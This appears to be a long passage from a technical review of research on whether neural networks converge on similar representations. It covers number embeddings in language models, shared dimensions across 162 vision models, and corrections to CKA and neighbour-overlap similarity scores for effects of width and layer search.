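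Adding residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM is better evidence. Its score rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, about the same as the Transformer's with a context of two tokens. The variance within groups also became less uneven across directions, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Recurrence therefore does not prevent readable remainders, and much of the LSTM's failure came from how its layers were connected.

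Fu and colleagues also tested eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including two Mamba models. All scored above 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10. The smallest, GPT-2, has fewer parameters than the controlled models, so the controlled models were not too small to score this high.

Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 varied much more across models. GPT-2 was at chance for all three, while DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, scored 99, 84 and 92. For division by 3, Mamba-2.8B scored 99 and the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B only 49, so size alone does not explain the differences.

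### Learning from addition alone

This structure can also come from sources other than text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on two addition tasks, using two seeds for each optimiser. In the first, numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the second, all numbers and sums were below 1,000 and each fitted in a single token.

With several tokens per number, each token of the answer is

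$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. To add 1,700 and 2,600, for instance, a model has to turn 700 + 600 into 300 and carry 1. The task forces it to compute remainders, and both optimisers produced the same peaks and near-perfect scores for division by 2, 5 and 10.

Single-token addition never wraps around, and its results depended on the optimiser and the seed. Scores stayed near chance. With Muon, peaks appeared at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, the model suddenly learned to add unseen pairs under one seed but never did under the other.

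These tasks use numbers of different sizes, but another experiment used six-digit addition with both of its tokenizers. Only the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual peaks and readable remainders. Tokenization can therefore determine whether models trained on the same sums learn similar number embeddings.

The base in which numbers are written determines which remainders a model learns. Models trained in base 10 scored perfectly on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, scores stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split because 2 is the only prime factor of 16. This explanation fits all three bases. Training in base 12, which splits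 into 3 and 4, and in base 9, which does not split, would test it further.

### Symmetry in which words occur together

Fu and colleagues show that readable remainders depend on which tokens occur together, but not what shape a given pattern produces. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive that shape for concepts such as months, years and places. They assume that how often two such words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them:

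$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $d_{ij}$ is their distance in time or space. January and March would then be related in the same way as June and August.

Simple word-embedding methods learn the main directions of a table of these relative frequencies. For the months, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, and the main directions of any such table are sines and cosines. Month $j$, counting from 0, therefore has the coordinates

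$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\dots\big)$$

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the later coordinates have smaller amplitudes, so they only add ripples to the circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. Word embedding models have no attention or recurrence, so these shapes do not require either.

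Karkada and colleagues also removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". With enough seasonal words, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the table's main directions.

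This agrees with the resampling experiment on numbers. Resampling gives every number the same relation to all other words, so the theory predicts that no geometry remains, while the peaks can persist because they come from frequencies alone. But the theory does not directly explain periods 2, 5 and 10, because it assumes that no position in a sequence is special, and round numbers are special. The proofs also apply only to word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that their representations have the predicted shapes.

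### Beyond numbers

Numbers are a favourable case because they have an exact order, remainders with definite right answers, and frequencies that already contain the periods of interest. Few concepts have all three, so the gap between shared peaks and readable structure may be smaller elsewhere. Fu and colleagues leave open whether this gap exists for months and weekdays. Štefánik and colleagues found a hint that months are readable. In each of six models, they trained a classifier on 11 months and tested it on the one left out, and it identified every month except the first in the list. They suspect that a flaw in the classifier caused this miss.

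A model may leave a structure unused in a particular computation even when that structure can be read from its representations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle, so it could have found the answer by moving around that circle. Instead, it added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February.

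Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The sum appeared around layer 18, but a circle for the answer month did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

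The features used to compute the sum had periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues located these features with ordinary addition problems. When they changed the same features in questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers shifted as predicted. They had to amplify the features tenfold, which suggests that other information also contributes. Two models that both arrange the months in a circle could therefore do arithmetic on them differently.

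## Which factor explains agreement among 162 vision models

Fu and colleagues could change one factor at a time because their language models were small enough to train repeatedly. Full-sized vision models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so researchers mostly compare large collections of released models, in which architecture, objective and data tend to vary together.

Comparing matched subsets of models reduces this problem. To test the effect of architecture, for example, a researcher can compare convolutional networks with transformers that were trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. The match is never perfect, because released models also differ in size, image augmentation and training schedule.

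Conwell and colleagues used this design in their 2024 study of what makes vision models resemble the brain. Huh and colleagues cite 2022 work by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that training data strongly affects that resemblance.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that recurred across the networks. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain scans.

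In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches and asked which factors give a model more shared dimensions. They took 156 models from the collection of Conwell and colleagues and added six CLIP models. The resulting set had 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers and three hybrids.

### Splitting each model into 50 dimensions

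Mahner and colleagues gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. For each model, they then computed the similarity of every pair of images:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the model's representation of image $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Next, they approximated this table with 50 dimensions that contain no negative values:

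$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\geq 0$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per image and 50 columns, called dimensions. Each entry shows how strongly an image belongs to a dimension. For example, one dimension might have high values for images of food and values near zero for all other images. Because every model received the same images, dimensions from different models can be compared directly, even if the models' layers have different widths.

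To see whether a dimension recurs in another model, the researchers paired the two models' dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine. Dimensions without negative values overlap somewhat by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled the images 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $a$. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$s_{\text{adj}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-a}{1-a}\right)$$

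For example, with a threshold of 0.2, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.375. A dimension's universality is its average adjusted score across the other 161 models, and a model's universality is the average over its 50 dimensions. Ranking the models by universality gave nearly the same order as ranking them by CKA (rank correlation 0.89).

One-to-one pairing is a strict test. Suppose one model has a single dimension for dogs and birds, while another has a separate dimension for each. With equal numbers of dog and bird photographs, the combined dimension has a squared cosine of only 0.5 with the dog dimension, even though both models distinguish these animals from everything else.

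### Shared dimensions and object categories

Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions. Repeated decompositions of the same trained model from different random starts had a median agreement of 0.84. If this is taken as the practical ceiling, the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of it. Mahner and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the ceiling doesn't account for differences between training seeds. Retrained copies would probably agree less, which would put the shared dimensions closer to the highest score that separately trained models could reach.

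Online participants looked at the 64 images with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions but in only 4% of the most shared ones. They judged that 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped images by an object or concept, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. Majority labels from two halves of the participants agreed only 57% of the time, but a check without human raters was consistent with their judgements. Features based on object names predicted the more shared dimensions better than the less shared ones, while simple image statistics did not.

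The photographs may favour this result because they are organised around kinds of object. The models' ranking stayed similar on a second image set (correlation 0.81), but that set also contains everyday objects, so neither set can show what models share on textures or medical scans.

Shared dimensions were also no more important than a model's other dimensions. Removing a shared dimension reduced the explained variance of the similarity table about as much as removing one that few other models had. A model can therefore share its main object categories with other models and still arrange images in a largely different way.

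Training determined which dimensions the models shared, but untrained networks with random weights agreed with one another about as much as trained networks did. Untrained networks had an average universality of 0.223 when compared with one another, slightly above the trained models' 0.196. When compared with trained networks, they scored 0.047, close to the 0.030 for random noise, which indicates that the two groups agreed on different dimensions.

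### The controlled tests

The table shows the five main tests. $\omega^2$ estimates the share of the variation in universality that the grouping explains, and Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Mahner and colleagues give an interval in their text only for architecture. The other intervals are rough calculations from their test statistics and the numbers of models. The corrected p-values are the original values multiplied by five to account for the five tests.

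| Factor | Models | Effect size (95% interval) | p, corrected | p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K | $\omega^2$ = 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Task | 23 ResNets from Taskonomy | $\omega^2$ = 0.60 (roughly 0.3 to 0.8) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 ResNets trained on ImageNet | $g$ = 1.76 (roughly 0.3 to 3.2) | 0.065 | 0.013 |
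| Matching views, captions or both | 9 ViTs from SLIP | $\omega^2$ = 0.38 (roughly 0 to 0.7) | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 6 models on each | $g$ = −0.18 (roughly −1.3 to 1.0) | above 0.99 | 0.75 |

A sixth comparison covered seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different web datasets. Their universality varied less than that of seven models drawn at random from the whole collection (p = 0.009).

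Universality was also unrelated to ImageNet accuracy in the 101 models with a reported figure (rank correlation −0.04, approximate interval −0.24 to 0.16) and to parameter count in all 162 (correlation 0.08, approximate interval −0.08 to 0.23). These intervals make strong overall trends unlikely, but neither test used matched subsets. The accuracy test may also leave out much of the range in capability, because the models without a reported accuracy probably include many that never learned to classify.

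### Does no factor matter?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. That fairly describes the collection of models as a whole, but their tests do not show that each factor has little or no effect.

The architecture result is the least certain, although its test included the most models. The interval for the share of variation explained by architecture runs from 0% to 29%. Only six of the 64 models were MLP-Mixers and three were hybrids, while the convolutional group ranged from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. That group also included gMLP, which does not rely on convolution. Such mixed groups make a difference between architectures harder to detect.

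The evidence that the objective matters is stronger. All the Taskonomy models had the same architecture and training images but learned different tasks. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the highest universality, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. Among individual tasks, object classification ranked highest and denoising lowest. The effect of 0.60 is a share of the variation within this family, where group averages ranged only from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection. The highest group average was still more than twice the lowest.

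The other two tests of the objective involved only ten and nine models. Contrastive methods had clearly higher universality than methods such as predicting an image's rotation, but the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level only before correction for multiple tests. In the SLIP family, models that learned only from captions scored lower than those that matched views of an image, with or without captions. These results are too uncertain to establish an effect or rule one out.

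For training data, the main comparisons involved only broad collections. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K both contain varied photographs, and the seven CLIP datasets all come from the web. A supplementary test included narrower data, using four AlexNets with the same objective:

| Training images | Universality |
|---|---|
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 0.056 |
| Scenes (Places-256) | 0.086 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
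| Varied photographs (ImageNet-1K) | 0.106 |

The model trained on faces had about half the universality of the one trained on ImageNet, even though the face dataset is more than twice as large. This comparison is only suggestive because it has one model per dataset, but it fits the low scores of the Taskonomy models, which were trained on images of building interiors. Narrow training data may make a model much less like the rest, while the choice among broad datasets may matter little.

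The CLIP comparison does not show that data is unimportant either. Random sets of seven models differ in architecture, objective and size as well as data, so their universality should vary more than that of seven models that differ only in data. If anything, the small spread among the CLIP models suggests that something they share helps determine their universality.

The most direct evidence that training can change universality comes from nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average increased from 0.203 to 0.258 (95% interval for the increase, 0.011 to 0.100). The further training kept the architecture the same but changed both the objective and the data, so the test does not separate the effects of those two changes.

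### What an average can hide

A model's universality is its average agreement with the whole collection, which can be the same for two families that differ greatly. Suppose there are ten convolutional networks and ten transformers. Any two models of the same type agree at 0.4, and any two of different types agree at 0.1. Every model then has the same average:

$$\frac{9\times 0.4+10\times 0.1}{19}\approx 0.24$$

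A test for differences in average agreement would find no effect of architecture, even though architecture determines every score. In the real collection the groups have unequal sizes, so if models agreed much more with their own family, the larger group would have a higher average. Mahner and colleagues also recalculated each score using only models from other architecture classes, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.83. Universality therefore probably does not depend mainly on a model's own family, but this correlation does not measure how much more alike two models are when they belong to the same family. Wu and colleagues tested that directly and could tell families of ImageNet models apart.

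The controlled tests also covered only the layer before the output. Average universality was 0.377 near the input, 0.349 in the middle and 0.243 in late layers. Architecture could matter more at these untested depths, since Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that ResNets and vision transformers reach similar representations at different relative depths.

For similar reasons, the results need not contradict the finding by Ciernik and colleagues that the objective determines how consistent similarity is across datasets. Universality is measured on one set of object photographs, whereas consistency measures whether the similarities between pairs of models hold across many sets of images. Two groups of models can have equal universality on the object photographs while only one keeps the same pattern of similarities on satellite images. When Mahner and colleagues held the architecture and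 images fixed, their estimates also suggested that the objective matters.

### Agreement with brains

Models with higher universality better predicted neural activity in two macaques (correlation 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (0.76). Mahner and colleagues suggest that shared dimensions reflect the visual world, which shapes both brains and models. But narrow training could also produce these correlations by making a model less like both other models and brains. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. The more universal half predicted 42% of human choices on average, against 37% for the other half and 33% by chance. Similarity to brains is a result of training, so it cannot be the factor that makes models agree.

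Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues avoided the uneven mixtures in released collections by training their own DINOv3 models. They fitted linear maps from a model's activations to brain activity, recorded from eight people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and from four with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity on images left out of the fitting. The low fMRI values below are averages over many parts of the brain:

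- For model size, they compared four models with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The average score rose from 0.096 in the smallest to 0.107 in the largest.
- For the amount of training, they followed a model with seven billion parameters. Its score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and half of the final score was present after about 2% of the training.
- For image type, they trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each. Everyday photographs gave higher scores than satellite images or microscope pictures of cells, although training improved the scores for all three.

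In these experiments, training raised the score several times as much as increasing model size did. But the study measured agreement between models and brains and did not compare the models with one another. Two models can predict brain activity equally well from different parts of their representations, so a factor that makes models more like brains does not necessarily make them more like each other to the same degree. All the models also shared a general design and an objective, so the study did not test the effects of those two factors.

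## Corrected scores and what remains of the capability claim

The claim that more capable models have more similar representations rests on similarity scores, some of which rise with model size regardless of what the models have learned. Gröger and colleagues identified two such distortions, one from width and one from depth. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so both distortions could make them look more alike than weaker models do.

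### Width raises the chance score

Two unrelated representations can have a high linear CKA because, in both, each input is much more similar to itself than to other inputs. If a layer has $d$ independent units with variance 1, an input's dot product with itself is about $d$, while its dot product with another input is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ in size. In a wide layer, the diagonal therefore dominates the table of dot products, so two such tables look alike even if only their diagonals match.

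To find the size of the effect, suppose that two models have $d$ units each and that all activations on $n$ inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers, and its square averages $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so

$$\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2\approx d^2n$$

In $X^{\top}X$, each of the $d$ diagonal entries is about $n$, and each of the roughly $d^2$ other entries has a square that averages $n$. The sum of squares is therefore about $dn^2+d^2n=dn(n+d)$. The same holds for $Y$, which gives

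$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2n}{dn(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

| Units per layer | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Neighbour overlap at $k=10$ has a chance level of about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs, however wide the layers are.

The distortion also affects models that have something in common. Suppose two models share a weak signal, and their CKA would be 0.25 if measured on unlimited inputs. With $n$ inputs and $d$ units, the calculation above gives $(0.25n+d)/(n+d)$. For 1,024 inputs, the score is 0.40 with 256 units and 0.85 with 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the shared signal is weak.

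Units in a real layer are correlated, so the layer has fewer effective dimensions than units and a lower chance score than the table suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the same chance-score formula used above for Parra's GPT-2 models. By that formula, two layers with 4,096 units but only 50 effective dimensions each would score about 0.05 by chance, instead of 0.80.

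Width still affects scores in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared the last layers of vision transformers within two families, using the same 1,024 images. The models in each family had the same objective and training data but differed in size. The score that chance could produce rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

The chance level of Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA's does, but RSA's stays near zero and SVCCA's hardly changes.

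### The best of many layer pairs

The scores that Huh and colleagues reported for vision and language models were the highest over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model offer 3,200. The highest of many scores tends to exceed a typical one even if chance produced them all. If unrelated layers score $\mu$ on average and vary randomly by about $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

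$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. With independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

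With 1,024 inputs, however, the random variation is small. Shi and colleagues derive its typical size as $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or about 0.0014, for a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. Differences between layers may matter more in real models, because a deeper model is more likely to contain a layer with many effective dimensions, and that layer's high chance score can raise the maximum.

### Correcting scores by shuffling

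Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions with one procedure:

1. Compute the score to report. If this is the highest score over all layer pairs, compute every pair and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and compute the same score again, including the search for the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle 200 to 500 times.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of 501 scores.
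5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the observed score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the corrected score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17.

Dividing by $1-\tau$ compensates for the narrower range left above a high threshold. In the weak shared signal example, the raw scores were 0.40 and 0.85, and the chance levels were 0.20 and 0.80. With those chance levels as thresholds, both corrected scores equal the true value of 0.25.

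Every layer of the shuffled model must receive the same shuffle, to break the link between the two models while leaving each model intact. If all 12 layers of a model had identical representations, for example, searching through them would amount to a single comparison. Shuffling each layer differently would turn that into 12 separate comparisons, and the highest score among them would set the threshold too high.

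In the simulations, correcting each layer pair separately and then keeping the highest corrected score left some of the inflation in place, because choosing the highest score still favours pairs that scored well by luck.

### The trend before and after correction

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions, which involved 12 language models and 17 vision transformers. The widest layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs. For each measure, they correlated the scores of the 204 model pairs with the capability ranking of the language models. Correcting Procrustes similarity takes a lot of computation, so they used it only for the 48 pairs that include one of four DINOv2 models.

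| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation with capability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

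Only neighbour overlap kept its trend almost unchanged, so Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours.

The corrected correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, but capability now accounts for only about 20% of the variation in CKA, compared with 74% before correction. The remaining trend is uncertain because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both no trend and a strong one.

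After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, and the dispute is over whether they share more of it as the language models improve.

Width cannot easily explain every lost trend. Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the table and has a chance level of zero for every layer pair, so the correction should hardly change it, yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. SVCCA also lost its trend, although width barely affects its chance level. The search over layers or the correction itself may be responsible.

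Further tests showed that, after correction, the models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them. RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth depends on the exact distances between close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, but its corrected scores were near 0, and most model pairs could not be distinguished from chance. Neighbour overlap rose most clearly with capability at $k=10$. At $k=100$ it levelled off among the larger models.

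Videos and their descriptions showed a similar pattern. Corrected CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose with language capability for the two largest video encoders. The smaller encoders seemed to limit agreement no matter how capable the language model was.

Gröger and colleagues note that similarity has no true scale against which to check a score, so they report whether there is evidence for convergence and do not claim to prove or disprove it. They also caution that their procedure assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains several photographs of each building, for example, the shuffles have to take those groups into account.

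The correction removes the effect of size on the score, but it cannot separate capability from size as a cause of real similarity.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself can make the CKA trend disappear. Shuffling produces the highest score at the layers with the most effective dimensions, but the real scores may peak at other layers, where chance similarity is low. In that case, the procedure subtracts the chance level of one layer pair from the score of another.

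The following example shows how this can reverse a trend. Each language model has two layers, which we compare with one layer of a vision model:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, observed score (chance) | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.10) |
| Late layer, observed score (chance) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.48 (0.45) |
| Highest score, corrected | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Middle layer alone, corrected | 0.44 | 0.50 |

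The larger model's middle layer is more similar to the vision model than the smaller model's is, and this difference remains when that layer alone is corrected. Correcting the maximum score across layers reverses the difference, because the larger model's late layer has a high chance level. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

In the original LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features without comparing the models. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

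This is a serious objection to reading the corrected CKA results as evidence against global convergence, but it does not establish that such convergence occurs. LLaMA came in only four sizes, so a single model can greatly change a correlation within that family. Fixing the layer can also miss the best match between models, since the best-matching layers may lie at different depths.

### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

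Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local and in ignoring the sizes of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences on the same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction.

A global measure that ignores the sizes of distances compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The more links their trees share, the higher two models score. After correction, tree overlap generally rose with capability and closely followed neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968).

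You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They gave each shared link the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j)-\log D_Y(i,j)|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' distances after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$ and 0.39 at $t=0.1$. On average, neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its unweighted value at $t=1$, 39.2% at $t=0.1$ and 5.8% at $t=0.01$. Tree overlap kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

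Some of this decline follows from the definition, because a stricter weight lowers any score unless the distances match exactly. It is more informative that, on both measures, agreement rose less with capability as the test became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, much more than on how far apart those inputs are.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a spanning tree contains a lot of local information. The shortest way to connect an input to the rest is through its nearest neighbour, so the tree includes every nearest-neighbour link. Shi and colleagues prove that these links make up at least half of any tree. In the vision-language pairs they studied, about 88% of the links shared by two trees were nearest-neighbour links. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts,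 but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

The distinction between relations and distances holds up better, and Shi and colleagues show how the training objective could produce it. In an idealised setting with a finite set of inputs, they compare two contrastive losses. As the training data grows, both learners arrive at the same order of distances, but a squared distance $D$ in one becomes

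$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2T)}\right)$$

in the other, where $T$ is the temperature. With $T=0.1$, squared distances of 0.2 and 1.0 become about 1.26 and 1.99. One pair of inputs is five times as far apart as the other in the first model, by squared distance, but only 1.6 times in the second. All nearest neighbours are the same in both, yet CKA stays below 1 however much data the models receive.

Random starting weights can have a similar effect. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another, and the second can undo any invertible change to the first. Shi and colleagues prove that, under idealised gradient descent, the learned representation still depends on the starting weights, which keeps CKA between two runs below 1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the difference between runs. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in these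 simple models, but some networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions behaved differently. The proofs therefore show that better training need not raise global similarity, but not whether this explains the results for large models.

### Larger input sets and newer models

The width distortion shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Repeating the CKA trend test on 100,000 image-caption pairs, with the layers chosen in advance, would largely avoid both distortions and the dispute over how to correct them.

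Koepke and colleagues used far more inputs, but mainly to test neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues argue that overlap at $k=10$ falls at least partly because the comparison becomes finer as the collection grows. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs, but the closest 0.001% of a million. In their own tests too, overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew with the number of inputs.

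The trend that remains after correction may also not extend to newer models. The language models in the recalculation date from 2022 and 2023, and Koepke and colleagues found that, on some measures of capability, agreement levelled off among stronger, newer models. Mahner and colleagues found no link between universality and accuracy among vision models.

### Local and global agreement between language models

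Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 open language models with one another. Eight were encoders such as BERT, two were versions of GPT-2, and six were more recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They used the second-to-last layer of each model and 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. Using a fixed layer avoids a search, and the chance level of RSA stays near zero, so neither distortion should affect their scores much.

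They modified RSA so that one measure covers every scale. First, they ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model. Write $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ for the ranks in the two models, after subtracting their weighted means. The score is a weighted correlation:

$$r_W=\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\ \sum W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

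The weight $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ covers all the sentences, the score is ordinary RSA.

Agreement was about 0.10 with the 50 nearest neighbours, about 0.31 with 2,000 neighbours and about 0.53 over all pairs. The models therefore agreed much more on which sentences are broadly alike than on the order of distances among close ones.

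Part of this gap could be a statistical effect. Restricting data to a narrow range usually lowers a correlation, as with height and weight among people of nearly the same height. The selection rule lowers it further, because it keeps pairs that are close in one model and far apart in the other. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that the score can be higher locally than globally, so their measure does not always produce such a gap. But a fairer comparison would use simulated distances with the same underlying agreement at every scale.

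Agreement did not fall in the same way when they restricted the sentences by meaning or form. They had a language model write 150 sentences for each of five categories and 50 variants of each sentence. RSA was 0.48 across the original sentences. Among variants of a sentence, it was 0.50 when the variants shared the same meaning, 0.52 for the same task, 0.46 for the same discourse context, 0.44 for the same relation between different people or things, and 0.33 for the same grammatical form.

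### Changed meaning and lists of words

To test what the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla altered the sentences for only one model. They compared the first model's distances between original sentences with the second model's distances between original and altered sentences. The correlation should fall if the alteration matters to the shared geometry.

Agreement fell sharply for logical scope, from 0.43 to 0.18. In these pairs, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" might become "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, nor did changing clause structure or reversing the order of two sentences. On such inputs, agreement seems to depend largely on the words the sentences share.

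The contrast is partly one of wording, because changing "Nobody" to "A person" replaces words, while swapping the president and the doctor keeps the same words. However, the effect of logical scope was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, which suggests that the models respond to more than the replaced words.

Completely scrambling the word order did reduce agreement. In another set of 750 sentences, agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received paraphrases. It dropped to 0.22 when that model received the same words in random order, and to 0.21 when it received a shuffled list of the content words. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer.

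When both models received word lists, agreement was 0.38, so two models still arrange the lists in partly similar ways. The lower score, from giving one model the list and the other the original sentence, shows that a model does not represent a list of words as another model represents the sentence they came from. Agreement was 0.34 on sentences with invented content words and 0.31 on lists of invented words alone, so a good part of the models' similarity does not require meaningful language.

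### A trend across models and a level within pairs

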